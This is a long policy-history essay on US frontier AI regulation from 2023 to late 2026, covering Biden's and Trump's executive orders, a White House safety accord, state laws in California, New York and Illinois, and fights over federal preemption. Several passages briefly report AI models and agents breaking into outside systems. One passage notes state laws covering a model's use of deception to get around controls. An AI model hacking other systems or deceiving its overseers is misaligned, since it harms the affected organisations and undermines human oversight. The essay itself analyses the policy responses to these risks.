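Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

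At its theoretical speed, a cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs often reach only about 40 percent of that speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials would therefore know about any single site that could quickly produce a model covered by the order.

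No publicly known model exceeded the reporting threshold when Biden signed the order. The research group Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By Epoch's estimates, the first released model to exceed it was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, four weeks after the reporting requirement ended. The order also covered planned training, so the government may have learned something about such models in advance, but it never published the reports.

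Biden relied on the Defense Production Act because it lets the government collect information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the needs of national defense. Critics thought he was stretching a Korean War law about supplies by using it to oversee software. The order also told Commerce to propose that cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. That part relied on a different law, on economic emergencies.

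The agencies acted quickly. By the end of January 2024 Commerce had begun to demand reports, and that September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on the risks of generative AI. The budget office issued two memos on how agencies should use and buy AI, and the Homeland Security Department set up an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. After a year the White House announced that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks on time.

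At that point Barnett's forecast looked very good. Biden had even provided for further tightening. Commerce could change the thresholds whenever it saw a need, and officials had to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

### What Trump abolished and what he kept

On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked Order 14110 in a directive that canceled 78 of Biden's actions. Three days later he signed Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which set a goal of American "global AI dominance" and directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that goal. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memos, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

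Trump published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended measures. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes its main instruments as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls. But parts of the plan were consistent with Biden's approach. It directed officials to test frontier models for national security risks, and it recommended research on how these models work inside, because that is still poorly understood.

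| Measure under Biden | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs and clusters | Ended with the order; Commerce had not finished the permanent rule |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left |
| Homeland Security's AI board | Lost its members in January 2025, with the department's other advisory committees |
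| AI Safety Institute at NIST | Kept testing, under a new name and with a new emphasis on security and foreign models |
| Budget office memos on federal use of AI | Replaced in April 2025; agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it |
| NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks | Kept, but the Action Plan wanted references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed |
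| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Sent back for revision in May 2025; the Action Plan then asked for stronger enforcement |

Trump mostly ended the legal requirements on AI companies but kept the government's technical experts. Allison's organizational model explains some of this. NIST had already hired people who could test models, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't depend on the reporting duty. The companies also wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute to survive. In October 2024 more than 60 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had asked Congress to make it permanent. Congress did not, so the institute's future depended on whoever ran the Commerce Department.

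In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The center can keep testing under this arrangement, but it may become harder to separate its findings from what the president's staff want to hear.

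### Party, money, China and voters

Partisanship explains the revocation well. Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed it. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024 and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Biden had put protections against extreme risks in the same document as policies on equity and civil rights, which made it easy for a Republican candidate to oppose all of it. A narrower order might have been less of a target, although Trump canceled so many of Biden's actions that he might have canceled it anyway.

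Most of the industry's money came later. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political spending, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who thought regulation would crush AI startups, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and gave millions of dollars to help elect him. Andreessen later said a meeting with Biden's officials about AI had alarmed him.

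But Trump's donors had differing views on AI regulation. Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million on the election, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and had supported California's safety bill. Donations also can't explain a promise that Trump made before the donors backed him. The donors probably had more influence over who ran AI policy after the election. David Sacks, an investor who had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco, became the White House's adviser on AI.

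The best evidence of lobbying comes from 2026. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the collapse of the May draft to industry complaints about overregulation. The final order asked for 30 days with each model, down from 90 in the draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's "latest victory".

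Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, some of the executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) also reports that some people in the industry missed Biden's approach. They had got rid of a published rule with a numerical threshold and now had to deal with officials who could decide case by case. The government had just cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models with one letter.

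Biden and Trump both cited competition with China, but they used it to justify such different policies that it explains little about why they chose them. Biden used it to justify restricting chip exports, and Trump used it to justify removing burdens on developers. In 2025 Trump's administration first tightened the chip controls and then relaxed them after lobbying by Nvidia. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, too late to have influenced that decision, though Trump soon called the model a wake-up call. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that by September 2026 Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of Xi Jinping. Xi was calling for safety measures, which makes it harder to argue that competition with China rules them out.

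Voters mostly wanted more regulation. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey later that year, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

But they did not vote on it. The main exit poll of 2024 asked people to choose the issue that mattered most to them from democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy, and did not list AI. Barnett was right that people care about not being killed by AI, but that preference restrains politicians only if they might lose an election over it. AI decided so few votes that a candidate could oppose the majority on it with little risk.

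### The administration's own case

Trump's officials gave three main reasons for the revocation. They said that Biden's requirements were burdensome and would slow private innovation, that AI should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Order 14179), and that the United States could lose its lead. In Paris, Vice President Vance also said he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

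Trump later used stronger language. His December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that American companies kept releasing stronger models while Biden's order was in force. The strictest duty it imposed was to file reports, and its threshold of 10^26 operations spared small companies, because few could afford a training run that large.

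A better argument for revocation is that the order could have led to stricter regulation. Commerce could lower the threshold without asking Congress, and other parts of the order pointed toward mandatory rules. Someone who believed that regulation only tightens had good reason to stop it early, before agencies hired staff and formed habits around it. Barnett welcomed the prospect of rules growing stricter with capabilities, while opponents of regulation expected the same thing and dreaded it. If enough people expect regulation to tighten, some of them will try to prevent it.

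This argument doesn't explain why the administration went more than sixteen months without replacing the reports. It could have kept the duty to disclose and dropped the rest. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), by the AP reporter O'Brien, quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, saying the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Warner is only about half right, because the new tests are voluntary, so Trump had not redone the compulsory part, and NIST's testers had never stopped working.

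### Who expected a backlash

The writer who warned in mid-2023 that the advocates might have succeeded too soon also thought support for them could fade. By 2028, he thought, the public would probably have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly and embarrass the politicians who had staked their reputations on it. Leaders would be harder to persuade just when the danger was becoming real.

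He recommended that advocates admit how uncertain the timing was, ally with researchers who worried about present harms such as bias, and not gloat, since they might lose the debate again within five years. He also noted that most AI researchers probably still didn't regard extinction as a serious and imminent concern, and might push back.

Several readers disagreed because they expected AI to be so impressive by 2033 that nobody would accuse the advocates of raising false alarms. Another reader replied that impressive and useful AI would have the opposite effect, because people would enjoy it, see little harm, and blame the doomsayers for slowing it down.

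That reply describes 2025 fairly well. In August of that year, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. But disappointment with such predictions cannot explain the revocation, because Trump had promised it when the alarm was only months old. The warning was right that political support was fragile and that people mistook a good year for a permanent victory. The hacking incidents of 2026 made the alarm of 2023 look less silly.

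Trump's promise in Iowa to reverse the order was the most useful forecast of whether it would survive. After that speech, anyone could estimate the order's chances from the election odds alone, which most forecasters put at about even by the fall of 2024. Barnett could not have known this when he wrote, a month before the speech. But he was still predicting a strong response by default in April 2024, when Trump was the likely Republican nominee and had been promising a reversal for four months.

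### A ratchet or a cycle

Scientific American headlined Cameron's (2026) article on the June 2026 order *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, and there was some reason to see the order that way. The White House disagreed, insisting that it was not overseeing all new models, and in the opening of the order Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of his predecessor.

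The people with influence had also changed. Biden had put the Commerce Department in charge of reports on AI models, while the 2026 order lists the Treasury first among the agencies responsible for frontier models. O'Brien reports that soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in Wall Street chief executives to warn them about it. The danger to banks had the attention of a powerful official, which is what one would look for under Allison's bargaining model.

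More followed in the fall, after several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists as follows:

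1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks the same thing independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. On December 3, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that companies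 have until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

| Date | Federal measure for frontier developers | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety promises to Biden | Yes |
| October 2023 | Order to report training runs and test results | No |
| January 2025 | Revocation of that order | Nothing left to refuse |
| June 2, 2026 | Tests of hacking ability before release | Yes |
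| June 12, 2026 | Order to cut off foreign users | No, but it applied only to Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Safety promises to Trump | Yes |

Federal AI policy appears to tighten steadily if measured from January 2025, with tests, then an accord, then deadlines, but if measured from July 2023 it appears to return to where it started after a little over three years. Of the six companies that signed Trump's accord, all but xAI had also made promises to Biden in 2023, Nvidia in a second round that September. Models are vastly more capable than they were in 2023, yet no general federal law or order requires their developers to report anything about them before release. Barnett's expectation that rules would get stricter as capabilities rose has failed so far at the federal level, though a looser version, in which rules tighten over decades with some setbacks, could still prove true.

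The June 12 order fits neither reading well, because both treat federal control as a single quantity that rises or falls, and the order made control harsher for Anthropic while it remained optional for everyone else. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had told O'Brien on June 2 that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the testing policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government did single out Anthropic, but it used a different power.

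One reversal and a partial return also barely amount to a cycle. A cycle would need something that keeps pushing policy back and forth, and elections are the obvious candidate. Trump's party lost heavily in the November 2026 midterms, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect more investigations by Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Investigators can compare a company's promises with its conduct, so the accord may gain some force that Trump did not intend.

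A statute would be the strongest evidence for a ratchet, because the next president could not revoke it alone. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal regulation that year "almost unimaginable". The new Congress might agree on it, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. A smaller test comes earlier, at the end of December, when it should become clear whether the companies have hired their auditors and, if they haven't, whether anyone in the government objects.

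## State laws and the fight over federal preemption

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Under Trump's accord, hiring an outside auditor is only a promise. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, twelve weeks before the accord. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation.

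California and New York had passed laws on the same models in 2025. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have been trying to stop states from regulating AI, mostly through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. By December 2026 they had not removed any of the three laws.

### Why one state's law can bind an industry

US states can pass AI safety laws without federal permission because the Constitution gives Congress specific powers and leaves the general power to legislate with the states. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so there is little federal law for a state law to conflict with.

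Courts can also strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses or whose burden on interstate trade far outweighs its benefits. This limit is less strict than it sounds. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of such rules the "California effect". A carmaker that has to build a cleaner engine for California may find it cheaper to sell that engine everywhere. AI fits the pattern even better than cars, because a developer trains one model for all its customers and anyone can read a safety policy published for Californians. Most of the leading American developers are also based in California, so they could not escape its laws just by refusing to sell there.

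Cars also show how a state can lose this influence. Federal law lets California set stricter emission standards with federal permission. In June 2025 Congress and Trump revoked permission for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and California sued.

None of the six scenarios, from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to *AI 2027*, gives state legislatures a role. Barnett's forecast of rules against deception is a partial exception, since a state law might satisfy its wording. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht does put the fight over state laws at the center of his account of 2026, but he wrote it after that fight had begun. He advises anyone who wants AI legislation to prepare for the months right after the midterm elections.

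California's law, New York's law and the Illinois legislature's vote all came within about eight months, so slow lawmaking is a weaker excuse for leaving out the states than for leaving out the EU.

### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.

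The bill would also have let the state's attorney general sue over violations that harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, that came to about $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. After Wiener softened the text in August, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it by wide margins.

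Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used for risky purposes. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Despite his first objection, the law he signed exactly a year later also applies only to the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. It dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, its shutdown requirement and most of the potential financial penalties.

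### From liability to disclosure

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced that he had asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose how they test and secure their models, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders check the companies' claims. One of the report's historical examples was the tobacco industry, which had known much more about the harm from cigarettes than it told the public.

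Wiener built most of these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

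Two provisions of SB 53 address problems that *AI 2027* had dramatized: the secrecy around a company's internal models and the public's dependence on leaks. The law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. It also forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law.

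California can fine a company that ignores its own framework, but the law does not say how much risk the framework may allow. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI therefore complies by publishing a cursory document, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law classifies as large.

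### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The amendments of early 2026 removed the ban, cut the penalties and adopted much of SB 53's wording. They also gave the state's financial regulator an office to oversee developers and some power to make rules.

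Illinois used the same text and added the audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws and a federal draft, and finds the same general structure in all four.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
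| Companies with the heaviest duties | Any that trained a covered model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown, yearly audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, reports on new models, whistleblower protection | Published framework, reports on new models, filings on ownership | Published framework, reports on new models, filings on ownership, whistleblower protection, audits |
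| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Never (vetoed) | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Not in force when Pritzker signed it |

The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed it. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 less than two years earlier. It changed its position partly because of the requirements left in the Illinois bill, since a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a state makes publication compulsory. Many AI companies had also accepted similar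 duties under the EU's Code of Practice.

### Ten years, then five, then none

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. The ban was a moratorium rather than ordinary preemption. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explains that preemption replaces state laws with federal ones, while a moratorium temporarily suspends the states' authority and need not put anything in its place.

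A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes. But its provisions have to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise with some exemptions, then abandoned it because she thought it still left children and musicians unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

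The opposition was unusually broad. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked the Senate to drop it. Child safety groups, unions and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also opposed it. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast. Only a few of these people were thinking about superintelligence. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers' voices, and the governors wanted to keep their states' right to make their own laws.

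The 99 votes to remove the moratorium make the senators look more united than they were. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's supporters had lost, and even Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. Many of the 99 would have accepted a different kind of preemption, as the next eighteen months showed.

### An order that left the laws in place

Republican leaders next considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave that up too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Instead, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can only give instructions to federal agencies, and this order directed them to put pressure on the states. It did not attempt to block state AI laws itself, although some headlines announced that Trump had blocked them. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block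 State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected that a president can't do that by decree.

The Justice Department had to form a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" laws and then withhold certain broadband money from the states that kept them. JD Supra's *March 2026* puts that money at about $21 billion. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when consumer protection law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

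The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but the other agencies were slower. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the list, the broadband conditions and the trade commission's statement, all due on March 11, had still not appeared. Meanwhile, White House staff had been calling legislators in Republican states about individual bills. The administration did produce the required proposal for a federal law, which was four pages long. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes its central argument, that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

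The administration acted most clearly in April, when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. A 2024 Colorado law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. It was the only state law named in the December order, Axios reported. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and its legislature later replaced it with a milder one. The administration can claim some credit for that, but Colorado's governor had had doubts about the original law since signing it, and legislators had already postponed it.

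The state laws on frontier models were untouched. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the new ones came from Republicans. Asked about Trump's threat, Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of the Illinois bill, replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent". The story also reported no sign that the White House had gone to court over a state's AI law, but it missed the case in Colorado.

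The order may have had less visible effects. If a legislator drops a bill after a call from the White House, there is little record of it. The threat to broadband money would matter most in rural states that were unlikely to regulate frontier developers anyway.

### What Congress has drafted

With the moratorium gone and the order weak, removing state laws required a federal statute, which needed Democratic votes in the Senate. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* put the number at seven and concluded that Republicans would have to offer something in return, which they began to do in 2026.

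| Proposal | Main duties or powers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House discussion draft, June | Published frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | No laws "specifically regulating" model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Similar duties, graded by the developer's size | Uniform national standards in place of a patchwork |
| Senate draft, September | A duty of care; a government power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws; negotiators have not published the text |

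Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, looked for a Democratic partner for months before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him on the first draft. According to Bullock, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded her. Their draft copies parts of SB 53 almost word for word. It would also add $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing center, move it out of NIST, and make it something close to a regulator. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and commission new reports every six months. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

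Obernolte and Trahan followed with the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill focused on the largest developers and most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The same month, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

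The Senate talks went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a draft by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In Cheng and Katzke's terms, this power is a serious lever of control, and it is close to a licensing requirement.

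SB 1047 included a duty to prevent catastrophes, a bar on unsafe releases and a way to shut systems down. Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it the wrong approach for California. Two years later, the Senate Republican leader was negotiating over the first two provisions.

None of these proposals became law before the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Any bill not enacted when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

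Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that Trump can veto any bill, and hopes that the threat of a veto will keep regulation light. Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, and Republican senators can block most bills before they reach him. So the bargain is the same as before the elections, except that Democrats now write the first draft. Trump has asked Congress for preemption more often than for anything else, so it is the most obvious thing to trade.

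### One rule or fifty

Supporters of a national rule usually argue that companies can't follow fifty different ones. This argument is currently weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws are nearly the same and a company can meet most of their requirements with one document. It is stronger for chatbots, hiring software and other uses of AI, where the states have taken different approaches.

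Bullock makes a better case, based on the federal government's capacity to regulate. If AI becomes a serious national security issue within a few years, he argues, only the federal government will have the money, expertise and constitutional authority to deal with it, and it should start now because it can't build a competent regulator in a few months. He uses auditing as an example. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least demanding. The remedy is an agency that licenses auditors, writes rules on conflicts of interest and revokes the licenses of lax auditors. He thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run such a system for technology companies based in other states.

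He also thinks that without a statute, officials improvise with powers that weren't designed for AI, as they did in the June order that shut off Anthropic's models. But he would vote against the Great American AI Act as drafted because of its preemption clause.

The difficulty is how broadly courts might read the phrase "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those that the draft would replace, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes its promise that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Bullock would call this a fair exchange if the clause replaced only those laws, but he expects courts to consider what a law does, whatever its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could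 no longer walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might be preempted if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains the model. A Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft's definition of an incident also omits a model's use of deception to get around controls, which all three state laws cover. Passing the draft unchanged would move the country further from the rules that Barnett predicted.

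The case for leaving states free to regulate AI rests on what they have done since 2024. After California's governor vetoed a strict bill, the state took account of the objections and passed a mild one. New York copied that law and gave a regulator some power to make rules, Illinois added auditors, and Congress borrowed from all three states. In a country with only one legislature, the veto would have ended the effort. Justice Louis Brandeis described states as laboratories in this sense in 1932, though the metaphor fits AI awkwardly because California's experiments affect everyone.

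Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would prevent states from going beyond the federal rules as new harms appeared. If Congress passed a three-year preemption in 2027, it would last until 2030. The AI Futures Project's slower schedule places the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, entirely within that period. Someone who takes that forecast seriously should want either a much stronger federal law or a clause that leaves states free to act if Congress doesn't. The Clean Air Act, which sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, is a model for the second option.

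### Where the pressure came from

Scenario writers expected regulation to come from the White House, the security agencies or a public frightened by a disaster. The state laws on frontier AI began with two or three state legislators and a few small advocacy groups. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction in 2023. Advocates therefore influenced the content of American rules as much in the states as they had in Washington, and their influence in the states lasted longer.

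They could not have defended those laws alone. Governors, child safety campaigners and attorneys general defeated the moratorium for their own reasons, which also saved the frontier laws. Some of them have since taken up the larger danger too. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately and to preserve the states' power to oversee it (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026)).

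The industry's dislike of state laws also pushed Congress toward federal rules, though unintentionally. Obernolte had wanted preemption with almost nothing in exchange. When that failed, he agreed to audits, reporting duties and a federal regulator so that he could try again. Without SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it, there would have been much less to preempt, and it is hard to see why a Congress that had ignored frontier models for three years would have drafted such rules in 2026, even after Mythos.

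These laws are weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed and than what the writers who feared superintelligence thought necessary, but they have proved more durable than any federal measure. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, but he can't revoke a state law, and neither a Senate vote nor an executive order has yet removed one that covers frontier models. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.
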